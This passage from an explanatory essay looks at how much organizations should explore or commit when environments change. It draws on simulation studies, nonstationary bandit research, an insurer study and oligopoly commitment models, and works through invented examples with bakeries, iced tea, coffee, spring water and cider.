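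The comparison with March is also less exact than it seems. In March's model, each answer has a 2 percent chance of changing per period. In Posen and Levinthal's, a 2 percent chance of a shock gives each alternative only a 1 percent chance of a new payoff, because a shock changes only half of them. March's rate of change is therefore closer to their 4 percent level, where they find the best τ is already falling.

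When shocks are very frequent, the choice of τ hardly matters. Even after 25 tries, an organization's estimate of an alternative that succeeds half the time is typically off by about 10 percentage points. If payoffs last 25 periods on average, a payoff will often change before the organization can estimate it well, let alone estimate the payoffs of the other nine alternatives. If every payoff changes every period, there is nothing to learn and all strategies succeed half the time.

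Exploration can still do harm when payoffs keep changing. In the model, an organization that explores gives up only the chance to use an alternative that looks better. Posen and Levinthal point out that if exploration also had a direct cost, an organization facing frequent change should err on the side of exploring too little. A plant faces such costs when exploring means changeovers, retooling and lost experience.

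### Two effects on knowledge

Change makes old knowledge less valuable, which gives organizations a reason to explore, but it also discourages exploration by shortening the useful life of whatever they learn next. Posen and Levinthal measured the two effects by freezing organizations' beliefs at period 400 and checking their accuracy at period 500. The drop in accuracy shows how much old knowledge the shocks destroyed. The difference in accuracy at period 500 between these organizations and those that had kept learning shows how much continued learning gained them.

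As the chance of a shock rose from zero to 1 percent, the loss of old knowledge grew quickly, so an organization gave up less by exploring. The gain from new learning grew too. The loss leveled off beyond 1 percent, while the gain leveled off beyond 2 percent and then shrank. When shocks were most likely, organizations had little knowledge to lose and could acquire little more.

The two effects combine in this invented example. A bakery has 100 weeks left on its lease and last compared flour suppliers 50 weeks ago, when it chose the best one. If prices have changed since then, the bakery will find a supplier that saves it $10 a week by comparing again, but the saving will end when prices next change. If they have not, it will find nothing better.

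| Chance of a price change each week | Chance that the old choice is out of date | Weeks that a new finding lasts, on average | Value of a new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | $0 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95 | $46 |
| 1% | 39% | 63 | $250 |
| 2% | 64% | 43 | $276 |
| 5% | 92% | 20 | $184 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | $50 |

If a comparison costs $200 in staff time, the bakery should make one when the weekly chance of a price change is 1 or 2 percent, but not when it is 0.1 or 5 percent. In the last row, the bakery can be sure that its current supplier is no longer the best, but it should still stay with that supplier because a better choice would be out of date in five weeks.

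### Exploring without deciding to

Organizations in the simulation also explored more when the world became turbulent, even if their τ stayed the same. An organization's favorite alternative tends to have an unusually high payoff, so a shock that redraws this payoff will probably lower it. Shocks also improve some of the alternatives that the organization had dismissed. As the organization tries both, its beliefs about their payoffs move closer together, so it explores more. Posen and Levinthal found that the spread of beliefs was nearly a third smaller when the chance of a shock was 8 percent than in a stable world.

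Under the choice rule, an organization switches more often when its ratings of the alternatives are closer together. Suppose an organization with τ at 0.5 rates one alternative at 0.8 and the other nine at 0.5. It will choose one of the nine about 2 percent of the time. If the ratings move to 0.7 and 0.55, that share rises to 31 percent, even though the organization has not decided to explore more. Posen and Levinthal call this an action bias. Because of it, τ does not directly measure how much an organization explores. An organization that lowers its τ in response to turbulence may still switch more often than it did before.

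In these simulations, a shock was as likely to improve an alternative as to worsen it. Posen and Levinthal also tried shocks that made the alternatives better or worse on average, keeping the chance of a shock at 5 percent. When payoffs were generally rising, organizations did best with a higher τ. An organization whose results improve tends to credit the alternative it is using. A shop in a booming town, for example, may conclude that it has chosen the right products, when other products would now sell even better. The organization then believes more strongly in its favorite and explores less, so it needs a higher τ to compensate.

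When payoffs were generally falling, poor results instead made the favorite look no better than the rest, so organizations switched more, and a lower τ worked best. In this model, a firm in a declining market already explores more than it should, though it will probably feel the strongest urge to try something new.

### Organizations that remember too much

The simulated organizations never forget anything, which *Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) describes as implausible in a changing world. Once a shock redraws an alternative's payoff, earlier results reveal nothing about the new payoff, yet they count as much in the average as later ones. Suppose an alternative has succeeded in 160 of 200 tries when a shock cuts its success rate from 80 to 30 percent. The organization will need about 133 more tries before its estimate of the success rate falls to 60 percent. If it had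 tried the alternative only 20 times before the shock, with the same 80 percent success rate, it would need about 13.

Posen and Levinthal's own results suggest that this problem is serious. They score knowledge as 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in the ten beliefs. Given how the simulation draws payoffs, an organization that had learned nothing and rated every alternative at 0.5 would score 0.5 on average. With τ at 0.5, their organizations scored 0.59 after 400 periods in a stable world. When the chance of a shock was 8 percent, they scored only 0.44, which is worse by this measure than having learned nothing.

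LiCalzi and Marchiori's second objection is that 500 periods are too few to show how the organizations perform in the long run. They repeated the simulation for 5,000 periods and added two ways of discarding old evidence. In the first, each time an organization chooses an alternative it has already tried at least 30 times, it compares the older half of the results with the newer half. The more the halves differ, the more likely it is to discard the older one. If the success rate was 80 percent in the older half and 50 percent in the newer, the chance is 30 percent. The second works the same way, but whenever the organization discards evidence, it also resets its belief to 0.5 for any alternative it has not tried since the previous discard.

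The second version did much better than the first in the long run. An organization needs to notice when its favorite has become worse, but it also needs to reconsider alternatives it rejected long ago. Both versions clearly outperformed the original whenever there were shocks. With τ at 0.5 and shocks in 0.5 percent of periods, the original organizations succeeded about 60 percent of the time over 5,000 periods. With shocks in 32 percent of periods, they did no better than chance.

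Posen and Levinthal's broader conclusion still holds after these changes, and in a simpler form. Over 5,000 periods, the best τ fell as shocks became more common, both in the original model and in the two new versions. The only exception was the step from no shocks to very rare ones, and LiCalzi and Marchiori regard the hump in the original graph as a visual artifact of including the stable world. Over 500 periods, the best τ also fell overall in the second new version and stayed roughly flat in the first. When LiCalzi and Marchiori reran the original model for 500 periods, they found a dip at 1 percent where Posen and Levinthal had reported a rise, though they think the dip might be noise. The claim that organizations should explore more as shocks rise to 1 or 2 percent is therefore not safe to rely on.

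The bakery example shows one reason why a longer horizon might remove the hump. If the bakery's lease never ended and it valued later savings as much as earlier ones, a new comparison would be worth $488 at a 0.1 percent chance of a price change, $395 at 1 percent, $318 at 2 percent and $185 at 5 percent. Comparing would be pointless only if prices never changed. When change is very rare, a comparison seldom finds a saving, but the savings it does find last long enough to make up for that.

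Both effects on knowledge also hold. They are clearest in the long run in the second version, where organizations lose more old knowledge and gain less new knowledge as shocks become more frequent. LiCalzi and Marchiori confirm that getting τ exactly right generally matters less in a more turbulent world. The action bias remains but is weaker. Organizations that discard old evidence still switch more often when shocks are frequent, but their beliefs stay further apart. LiCalzi and Marchiori did not retest what happens when payoffs rise or fall on average.

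### More exploration does not cure a long memory

Exploring more does not always solve the problem for an organization with too much old evidence. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove this in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. They consider a learner that usually picks the option with the best average so far but tries one at random in a fixed share of rounds. One option always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until about halfway through, then pays 1.

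Each early try of the second option adds a zero to its average. After the change, the learner must collect as many ones as it has zeros before this option looks as good as the first. A learner that explores more collects the ones faster, but it also starts with more zeros. Mendelson and Tadmor show that however often the learner explores, in the worst case it falls behind a learner that always picked the best option by at least one-eighth of a point per round. Over 8,000 rounds, a single change can therefore leave it at least 1,000 points behind.

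Forgetting old results can also hurt a learner. A common way to handle change is to use a sliding window, which considers only recent results. If the window is short, the learner keeps forgetting which options are bad and has to try them again. If it is long, old evidence affects the learner's choices for too long after a change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window length avoids both problems for one standard sliding-window method. Even if the world changes at most once, the method's worst-case loss over *T* rounds grows at least as fast as *T* to the power 2/3, while other methods can keep the loss close to the square root of *T*. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

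Levinthal returned to the 2012 result in *Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025), using a simpler form of forgetting. Beliefs move a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, so older results gradually count for less. If the fraction is 0.1, an organization that rates its favorite option at 0.8 and every other option at 0.5 will switch after five failures in a row. If its 0.8 were instead the average of 200 tries, it would take more than 120 failures in a row to make it switch.

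With ten alternatives, 100 periods and no shocks, organizations did best when they learned slowly, with a fraction of 0.1, and always chose the alternative that currently looked best. They earned about 11 percent less than they would have by choosing the best alternative every time. Organizations that averaged all their experience earned about 12 percent less than that benchmark, even with the best τ for that way of learning. Levinthal and Schliesmann conclude that the original organizations needed random exploration mainly because their beliefs had become hard to change.

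With shocks, the best τ also stayed close to zero at every level of turbulence, so neither the rise nor the fall in the 2012 result appeared. The best speed of learning did change, but only slightly. With a 32 percent chance of a shock, organizations did best with a fraction of 0.3, but they still lost about 30 percent, compared with 31 percent at 0.1.

These organizations still try new alternatives, but only after a run of bad results has made their current choice look worse than the others. This works when individual results are noisy and the main danger is abandoning a good alternative after bad luck, but it works less well when results are clear and there are many alternatives to search. Levinthal and Schliesmann also simulated a choice among 100 alternatives whose payoffs stayed the same and could be learned in a single try. An organization that always chose what looked best stopped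 at the first alternative that paid more than 0.5, and moderate random exploration improved its results.

### Knowledge that lasts

All these organizations follow simple rules, whereas *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) derives the best policy for a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random. Depending on how often the curve changes and how heavily the monopolist discounts the future, the best policy is either to experiment a great deal and follow demand closely, or to experiment moderately and follow it poorly. The policy jumps from one to the other at a threshold. Posen and Levinthal cite this work as showing that more frequent changes can lead even a monopolist that follows the best policy to experiment less.

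Some alternatives may also change faster than others, so an organization has to decide what to explore as well as how much. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins. Each round, a player tosses one of them and wins $1 if it lands heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and after each round there is a 99 percent chance that someone secretly replaces it with a new coin chosen the same way.

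The player should always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a round. A single toss of the second coin reveals everything about it, but that information is of little use because the coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next round, and the new one will have about an even chance of landing heads. Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, keeps tossing the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents a round.

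The answer changes if the second coin lasts longer. In a variation not in the paper, suppose the chance of replacement is 0.1 percent and the game has no fixed end. A player who tries the second coin and keeps tossing it until it lands tails can expect to make about $9 more than a player who stays on the first. At a 1 percent chance of replacement, the gain is about one cent. If replacement is any more frequent, trying the second coin loses money.

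Liu and colleagues call this property the durability of information. Their method explores an option less when the information gained would soon be out of date, and it outperformed Thompson sampling in all their simulations of changing environments. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) develops the related idea that exploration should aim to learn which options will be best in the future, since a learner may know for certain which option is best today and still have no idea which will be best tomorrow.

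*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that an agent in a changing world should usually never stop exploring. This is compatible with Posen and Levinthal's findings, though it at first seems to contradict them. In a stable world, a good learner explores heavily at first and then less and less, since it eventually knows enough. Posen and Levinthal's organizations cannot do this because each keeps the same τ for all 500 periods. For a learner that can cut back, even rare change is a reason to keep exploring a little, while frequent change reduces the value of each exploratory attempt. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) describes trying to follow the best option as futile when change is extremely rapid.

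A learner can also adjust how much it explores according to how recently it detected a change. Some methods discard all past results and restart when they detect a change, but they must keep trying neglected options or they will miss changes in them. If they explore at a constant rate, they need to know in advance roughly how many changes to expect. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) removes this requirement by lengthening the gaps between bouts of exploration roughly with the square root of the time since the last restart. If the gap is 10 rounds when 100 have passed since the restart, it will be about 100 rounds when 10,000 have passed. The learner explores less and less often until it detects a change, then returns to frequent exploration.

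## Which kinds of change favour staying the course

Each shock in Posen and Levinthal's simulation redrew payoffs at random, so an organization that did not change through ten shocks was usually not much worse off than one that did not change through three. Real change often has a direction, as when customers want a little less sugar every year, and then an organization falls further behind the longer it stays the same.

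A firm can learn little about whether to stay the course from the mere fact that its environment is changing. *Revisiting The Role Of The Environment In The Capabilities–financial Performance Relationship* pools the results of 115 studies to compare ordinary capabilities (skill at running the current business) with dynamic capabilities (skill at altering it). Both were associated with better financial performance, to a similar degree, and both associations were stronger in changing environments than in relatively stable ones, so the results give a manager who can build only one little basis for choosing between them.

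### Trends and reversals

Stieglitz and colleagues varied the direction, size and frequency of change separately in a bandit model. They found that frequent changes of direction make exploration less valuable and give a decisive advantage to inert organizations, which restrict exploration. Persistent trends favour exploration and flexibility.

An invented example shows why the direction of change matters. A company sells iced tea with 10 teaspoons of sugar per bottle, exactly what its customers want. The amount they want then changes by one teaspoon every year. The company loses $10,000 a year for each teaspoon its recipe is off. It learns what customers wanted only at the end of each year, and changing the recipe costs $5,000. It can either stay at 10 teaspoons or switch each year to the amount customers wanted the year before.

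| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend:** teaspoons wanted | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Miss if the company stays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Miss if it follows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reversals:** teaspoons wanted | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Miss if the company stays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Miss if it follows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the recipe to follow customers' tastes costs $60,000 in lost sales and $25,000 for five new recipes, or $85,000 in total, whether tastes follow a trend or keep reversing. Keeping the old recipe costs $210,000 under the trend but only $30,000 under the reversals. Tastes change equally often and by equal amounts in both cases, but the trend moves them steadily further from the old recipe, while each reversal brings customers back to it.

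Even if new recipes were free, a company that followed customers' tastes would still lose on the second path, because each new recipe reaches the shops just as customers change their minds. A company that noticed the pattern could change its recipe in advance and always match their tastes, but the six new recipes would also cost $30,000, so it would do no better than a company that never changed its recipe.

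Reversals favor staying only if they tend to bring customers back. If a coin toss decided the direction each year, tastes would drift at random, and staying would cost $87,500 on average over six years, slightly more than following. Over a longer period, staying would do worse still, because the expected distance between tastes and their starting point keeps growing. A firm that can't predict the direction of the next change therefore has a good reason to stay only if it also has some reason to think that earlier conditions will return.

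The cost of staying also depends on where the firm is when it decides to stay. If the company had started at 6 teaspoons on the path with reversals, staying there would have cost $210,000 and following every change would have cost $105,000. Moving once, to 9 teaspoons in the second year, and then staying would have cost $65,000. Stieglitz and colleagues similarly advise firms in markets with frequent change and short-lived opportunities to find the actions that perform well on average, whatever the volatility, and concentrate on those.

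### Large shocks and lucky winners

Stieglitz and colleagues find that large but infrequent shocks also reward exploration. Suppose the iced-tea company's customers go from wanting 10 teaspoons of sugar to wanting 4 in the first year, and then stay there. The total change in taste is the same as in the trend example, but now keeping the old recipe costs $360,000, while following customers' tastes costs only $65,000. The company pays for one new recipe and benefits from it for five years.

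They also find that greater variance in the environment rewards exploration. The iced-tea example can't explain this, since bigger reversals would only make following more expensive. A likely explanation is that a firm with many alternatives gains more from searching when their payoffs differ more. If ten alternatives have normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 10, the best of them is on average about 15 above the mean. With a standard deviation of 20, it is about 31 above, while the cost of searching may be the same.

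They also found that in dynamic environments, the best-performing organizations were generally more inert than the less successful ones. That alone is not a reason to be inert, because a strategy can produce the most successful firms and still do worse on average. Suppose 100 firms each pick one product and keep it. By luck, half pick a product that earns $10 million a year, and the other half pick one that earns $4 million. Another 100 firms keep searching and earn $8 million each. The 50 most successful firms are all inert, but so are the 50 least successful, and the average inert firm earns $7 million, less than the average searcher.

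### Searching further instead of more often

A firm that explores must also decide how far from its current practice to look. In *Organizational adaptation in dynamic environments*, Srikanth and Ungureanu (2025) simulated this decision, which they call exploration breadth, separately from exploration propensity, or how much a firm explores. As the environment became more dynamic, the simulated firms did best by choosing options further from the status quo whenever they explored. Whether they should also explore more depended on how sensitive their decisions were to the perceived attractiveness of the options.

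The advice to look further makes sense if similar practices tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a café sells hot coffee and could try either a different roast or ice cream. In this invented example, payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The payoffs of the two roasts have a correlation of 0.9, and those of coffee and ice cream have a correlation of 0.1. The table shows the expected gain from learning what an alternative would earn and switching only if it would earn more.

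| | Different roast | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Current coffee earns 15 more than the average option | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Change has reduced current coffee to the average | 1.7 | 4.0 |

While the coffee sells well, another roast will probably sell well too, and may sell slightly better. Ice cream is unlikely to match either. If sales of the first roast collapse, the cause has probably hurt the second as well, so the café then has more to gain by trying something unrelated. It can get more from each trial without running more trials than before.

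The café may not need to decide to explore more, either. A firm whose choices depend strongly on how it rates its options will search more anyway once its preferred option starts doing worse than expected, as Posen and Levinthal's organizations did. A firm whose choices respond less to its ratings may need a different adjustment. This may be one reason the best amount of exploration depends on how a firm makes decisions, while the advice on distance does not.

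Distant options usually cost more to adopt, because less of the firm's experience and equipment carries over. In the example, if switching to ice cream cost about 6 and switching roasts cost nothing, trying either would be worth about the same after the change. A café with costly, specialized coffee equipment might therefore be right to keep trying different roasts.

Evidence on how firms reorganize also favours smaller changes in one respect. A reconfiguration adjusts units within the existing structure, for example by merging two divisions, whereas a restructuring changes the structure itself. Girod (2016) found that in dynamic environments, reconfigurations were associated with better financial results and restructurings with worse ones, the reverse of the general pattern. This doesn't contradict the simulation, since a firm can try an unfamiliar product without rebuilding its organization.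 A firm in a fast-changing market might benefit from searching widely for products while keeping its basic structure.

### Hard to judge or hard to find

Before responding to bad news, a firm has to work out whether anything has changed. *Cautious Exploitation* contrasts problems of discovery, where good alternatives are hard to find but easy to recognize, with problems of evaluation, where even a good alternative sometimes gives bad results. Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament was mainly a problem of discovery. He had many materials to try, but he could easily tell whether each one glowed well enough. A new way of organizing product development is harder to judge, because a good process can still produce a product that fails.

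The main simulation combines the two difficulties. An organization chooses among 100 alternatives over 100 periods, and each choice succeeds or fails. The best strategy was again to update beliefs slowly and always choose the alternative that currently looked best, which Levinthal and Schliesmann call cautious exploitation. It earned about 21 percent less than always choosing the alternative that was actually best, while slow updating with the most exploratory setting they tested earned about 44 percent less.

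Cautious organizations did better because they kept good alternatives once they found them, even though they searched less effectively. They typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 alternatives, and the best one they tried was better than about 90 percent of the full set. The most exploratory slow learners tried about 60 and found one better than about 99 percent, but they did not stay with what they found. Of the organizations using a top-tenth alternative in period 99, nearly all the cautious ones still used it in period 100, compared with about 5 percent of the exploratory ones. Cautious organizations also got stuck on mediocre alternatives more often, but they lost less from this than they gained by keeping good ones.

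Random exploration does particularly badly when there are many alternatives. At the most exploratory setting, an organization that rates its favorite at 0.8 and nine others at 0.5 each chooses the favorite 69 percent of the time. With ninety-nine others, that falls to 17 percent, because the small chances of choosing each of them add up.

Exploration became useful again in the noise-free version of this simulation, where trying an alternative once was enough to learn its exact value. In that version, moderate exploration did best when combined with fast updating.

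The paper suggests that Google faces both problems. Its engineers can test a change to the search algorithm quickly and get clear results, so they can try many. Early experiments with laser sensors for driverless cars gave much less information about whether the whole project would succeed, so one disappointing result was a poor reason to drop it.

To a firm, a run of bad luck looks much like a change that will soon reverse, and slow updating protects against both. Slow updating works badly when there is a lasting trend. If the best choice moves one unit a year in the same direction, a firm that moves a tenth of the way toward the latest evidence each year will eventually be ten units behind, while one that moves halfway will be two behind. Levinthal and Schliesmann's shocks redrew payoffs at random, so their results on turbulence don't cover this case. Levinthal and Schliesmann also simulated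 pure discovery only in a stable world, so it remains unclear how much exploration is best when alternatives are easy to judge but keep changing.

### Insurers in calm and turbulent years

In *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018) looked for such differences among real firms. They started with the 81 companies in a global insurance index in 1999, excluded 11 brokers and 13 firms with too little data, and followed the remaining 57 until 2014.

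To measure strategy, they collected 34,853 press releases and counted words associated with exploration, such as "experimentation", and with exploitation, such as "refinement". They adjusted the counts for each firm's usual writing style. They then multiplied exploration's share of these words by exploitation's share to get a balance score. A firm with an even split scores 0.25, a firm with a 90/10 split scores 0.09, and a firm that only explores or only exploits scores 0. To measure how well a firm maintained its balance, they averaged the score over three quarters.

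The researchers treated 1999–2005 as a time of discontinuous change. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had neither regarded terrorism as a major risk nor excluded it from their policies. The attacks and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 forced them to rethink how they modeled risk. The researchers considered change in 2006–2014 more gradual because the disasters of those years did not alter insurers' practices in the same way.

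| | 1999–2005 | 2006–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Mainly discontinuous | Mainly gradual |
| Firms in the analysis | 53 | 47 |
| Effect of balance on quarterly return on equity (standard error) | −0.0153 (0.0062) | +0.0160 (0.0064) |
| Difference associated with a 50/50 split instead of 90/10 | −0.24 percentage points | +0.26 percentage points |

Maintaining a balance went with lower returns in the turbulent years and higher returns in the calmer ones. Both effects are statistically significant but small. Return on equity averaged about 3.1 percent a quarter, and a typical difference in balance (one standard deviation) went with a difference in returns of only about 0.1 percentage points. Firms' returns varied about twenty times as much.

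The sign of the effect in the turbulent years fits Stieglitz and colleagues' finding that flexibility helps when shocks are large and rare, if we read a steady balance as a kind of inertia. But the balance score can't show what the more successful firms did instead. A firm that stayed the course by devoting 90 percent of its words to exploration every quarter would score 0.09, as would one that did the same with exploitation. A firm that swung between those extremes each quarter would also score 0.09, even though it didn't stay the course. The study therefore tests whether a steady mix of exploration and exploitation improves performance, not whether commitment to one path does.

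The division into periods is also debatable, because the calmer period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when the American government had to rescue the insurer AIG. Luger and colleagues partly address this with a second test on the full sample, which replaces the two periods with a measure of how volatile sales growth was in each firm's lines of business. Balance was again associated with worse performance where volatility was higher.

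They also conclude that balance reinforces itself, because firms with a higher balance score changed their mix less in the next quarter. Some of this pattern may be arithmetic. A firm with an even split can shift its exploration share by at most 50 percentage points, while a firm at one extreme can shift it by 100. If the share were a new random number between 0 and 1 every quarter, each extra 0.1 of balance would go with 0.1 less change on average. Among the insurers, each extra 0.1 went with about 0.06 less change. The steadiness of the balanced firms is therefore weak evidence that managers were defending a strategy.

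### Survivors and chosen strategies

Luger and colleagues started from the index as it stood in 1999, which avoided choosing only firms that later succeeded. But they had to leave out firms with too little data, and a firm that fails or merges stops publishing accounts. If the firms that suffered most from a strategy disappear, that strategy will look better among the rest. In the earlier example of 200 firms, if all the inert firms earning $4 million had closed, the surviving inert firms would average $10 million and seem to have beaten the searchers. The insurance study doesn't report how the missing firms' strategies differed, so we don't know the size or direction of any such bias.

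Press releases are also an imperfect record of strategy. Two specialists who read 1,000 of them mostly agreed with the software's classification, so the word counts reflect something about what firms announced. But firms may keep their most exploratory projects secret, and they have the most reason to do so when those projects are promising.

A harder problem is that the insurers chose their own strategies. Suppose managers expect losses and cancel experimental projects to save money. The firm's balance score falls, and its profits fall a few quarters later, even if the cancellations did not cause the losses. Balance would then be correlated with higher returns. In turbulent years the bias could instead favour concentrating on one kind of activity, if the firms that could afford to do so were those with the strongest finances.

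Luger and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation by measuring performance several quarters after strategy and by removing the part of the balance score that past performance could predict. Neither step removes the effect of information that managers had before it appeared in the accounts. They acknowledge that the best test would assign strategies to firms at random, but insurers are unlikely to agree to this.

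## Commitment when rivals are watching

In most of the models so far, a firm that gives up an option changes only its own prospects. But a competitor may behave differently once it knows that the firm can't change its mind. Strategic commitment means giving up an option to influence what others do. In *Inflexible Repositioning*, Cong and Zhou (2019) quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that "a party can strengthen its position by overtly worsening its own options". The free-option argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an agent whose options no one else observes.

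### Two springs and one market

In an invented example, two firms bottle identical spring water at no cost. The price of a bottle is *a* minus their total output, so *a* measures the strength of demand. It averages 12, has variance *V* and never falls below 6. Each firm can fix its output either before or after learning *a*.

Suppose both wait. If its rival makes *r* units, a firm that makes *q* units earns *q*(*a* − *r* − *q*), which is highest when *q* is half of *a* − *r*. Both firms are doing their best only when each makes *a*/3. The price is then also *a*/3, so each earns *a*²/9. The average of *a*² is the square of the mean plus the variance, or 144 + *V*, so each firm expects

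16 + V/9.

Now suppose one firm commits to making *q* units, and its rival sees this and waits. After learning *a*, the rival makes (*a* − *q*)/2, which brings the price to (*a* − *q*)/2 as well. The committed firm therefore expects

q(12 − q)/2,

which is highest when *q* is 6 and comes to 18. The rival expects 9 + *V*/4. Committing is better than waiting as long as 18 is more than 16 + *V*/9, which means that *V* must be below 18. That is a standard deviation of about 4.2.

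| Variance of demand | Firm that commits while its rival waits | Its rival | Each firm if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| 9 | 18 | 11.25 | 17 |
| 18 | 18 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 36 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

Commitment gains the firm 2 and gives up an option value of *V*/9. The gain comes entirely from the rival's response. If *a* turns out to be 12, a firm that has committed to 6 units leads its rival to make 3 instead of 4, so the price is 3. If the rival had still made 4, the price would have been 2 and the committed firm would have earned 12. A firm with no rival would gain nothing by fixing its output early.

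### Unseen, reversible and matched commitments

This comparison assumes that the rival sees the commitment, believes it and waits. If the rival can't see it and goes on making *a*/3, the committed firm expects to earn 12 from its 6 units. Its best fixed output would be 4 units, which would earn 16, and waiting would always earn at least that much.

A commitment that the firm can undo doesn't work either. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, with *a* at 12, the first firm could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its own output from 6 to 4.5. A rival that expects this has no reason to stop at 3. If both can keep adjusting, they end up back at 4 units each.

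The rival may also commit. If both firms fix their output at 6, each hoping to lead, and *a* is 12, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A firm that has seen its rival commit to 6 does better to wait, which earns it 9 + *V*/4, than to fix its own output, which earns it at most 9. But when both decide at the same moment, neither can count on the other to wait, and nothing in the example determines which one should lead.

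### Which firm stays committed

A difference in costs can determine which firm leads. In *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, Dewit and Leahy (1999) consider two firms that can invest in equipment that lowers their unit costs, either before or after they learn how strong demand is. Both firms choose their output after learning demand, so a firm that invests early still has some flexibility. Early investment helps a firm strategically because lower unit costs lead it to produce more, which makes its rival produce less.

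As an example using their formulas, suppose that the price at which nobody would buy exceeds each firm's initial unit cost by 100 on average, and that cutting unit cost by *k* costs 2.5*k*². With no uncertainty, each firm earns 1,148 if both invest late and 1,101 if both invest early. If only one invests early, it earns 1,171 and the other earns 1,065. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by investing early whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

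When uncertainty is high enough, rival firms stop investing early. Dewit and Leahy find that the firm with lower costs keeps investing early at higher levels of uncertainty than its rival. If the second firm's initial costs are 20 higher, so that its margin in the example is 80 instead of 100, it stops investing early once the standard deviation of demand exceeds about 25. The lower-cost firm continues until about 43. Between those levels, the lower-cost firm invests early while the other waits. A plausible reason is that the lower-cost firm sells more, so it gains more from a given cut in unit cost.

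When the cost difference is only 3 percent of the margin and uncertainty is intermediate, Dewit and Leahy find that either both firms invest early or both wait, unless equipment is very expensive. In that case, the small difference is again enough to make the lower-cost firm the leader.

### Volatility and market size together

Boyer and Moreaux study the choice of plant rather than the timing of investment. In their model, an inflexible plant makes one fixed quantity, while a flexible plant can make any quantity but costs more to build. Two firms choose their plants before they know demand, then choose their output once they know it. An inflexible plant acts as a commitment because the rival knows it will run at capacity.

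The table below applies their formulas to invented figures. A fixed plant makes 10 units, a flexible one costs 10 more per period, and there are no other costs. As with the springs, the price is demand minus total output. Demand varies evenly around its average and never falls below 20.

| Average demand | Two fixed plants | One of each | Two flexible plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | V below 4 | V above 4 | Never |
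| 30 | V below 40 | V from 40 to 90 | V above 90 |
| 35 | V below 15 | Never | Any V |
| 40 | Never | Never | Any V |

At an average demand of 30, a firm free to choose its output would make 10 units on average, so the fixed plant is the right size. A flexible plant's only benefit is that it can adjust output as demand changes. That is worth *V*/4 against a fixed rival but only *V*/9 against a flexible one, because a flexible rival also expands in good years and takes some of the extra sales. The first flexible plant therefore pays for itself when *V* reaches 40, and the second only when *V* reaches 90.

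In the smaller market, the fixed plant makes more than the 8 units its owner would otherwise choose. A flexible rival responds by cutting its average output to 7. The fixed plant then earns 70, while a flexible plant in its place would earn about 55, so one firm stays fixed. In the largest market, a fixed plant's 10 units are too few, which leaves room for a flexible rival to expand. Both firms then choose flexibility, however steady demand is.

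When average demand is 35 and volatility is low, two firms can get stuck in what Boyer and Moreaux call a flexibility trap, where both keep flexible plants even though both would earn more with fixed ones. With no volatility, two firms with flexible plants earn 126 each, and a firm that switched to a fixed plant on its own would earn 125. If both had fixed plants, they would earn 150 each and neither would want to switch.

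Boyer and Moreaux also find that rising volatility can make two firms swap technologies. Suppose one firm chooses first in the same example with an average demand of 29. When *V* is between 39 and 59, the first firm takes the fixed plant and leaves the flexible one to its rival. Above 59, the first firm takes the flexible plant and the second does better with the fixed one. The second firm is responding correctly to the first firm's choice, though an observer might think it a mistake to give up flexibility as the market becomes less predictable.

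Boyer and Moreaux also find that a fixed plant can prevent entry in some industries and a flexible plant in others. With steady demand of 24, a newcomer in the example could earn 40 against a fixed plant and 70 against a flexible one, before paying to enter. If entry cost 50, only the fixed plant would keep it out. With demand of 40, the newcomer could earn 215 against a fixed plant and 168 against a flexible one, so if entry cost 200, only the flexible plant would keep it out.

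### When uncertainty favors the rigid firm

In the examples so far, enough uncertainty always makes waiting or flexibility more attractive, but Cong and Zhou describe a market in which the opposite happens. Their model can be pictured as two cider makers who place their drinks on a scale from dry to sweet. Customers' tastes are spread evenly, at first from −1 to 1, and a customer likes a cider less the further it is from their taste. The makers start at −1.5 and 1.5, one drier and one sweeter than any customer's ideal, because similar ciders would lead to fierce price competition.

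Before tastes change, each maker decides whether to fix its recipe permanently or stay free to change it. Tastes then either spread out or move toward the middle. Flexible makers adjust their recipes at no cost, and then both makers set prices.

The figures below come from putting invented numbers into Cong and Zhou's formulas. In both columns, tastes extend 0.8 from the middle on average, and the two possible outcomes are equally likely.

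| Expected profit | Tastes extend 0.7 or 0.9 | Tastes extend 0.3 or 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each maker, if both are flexible | 195 | 267 |
| Rigid maker with a flexible rival | 179 | 273 |
| Flexible maker with a rigid rival | 245 | 275 |
| Each maker, if both are rigid | 240 | 240 |

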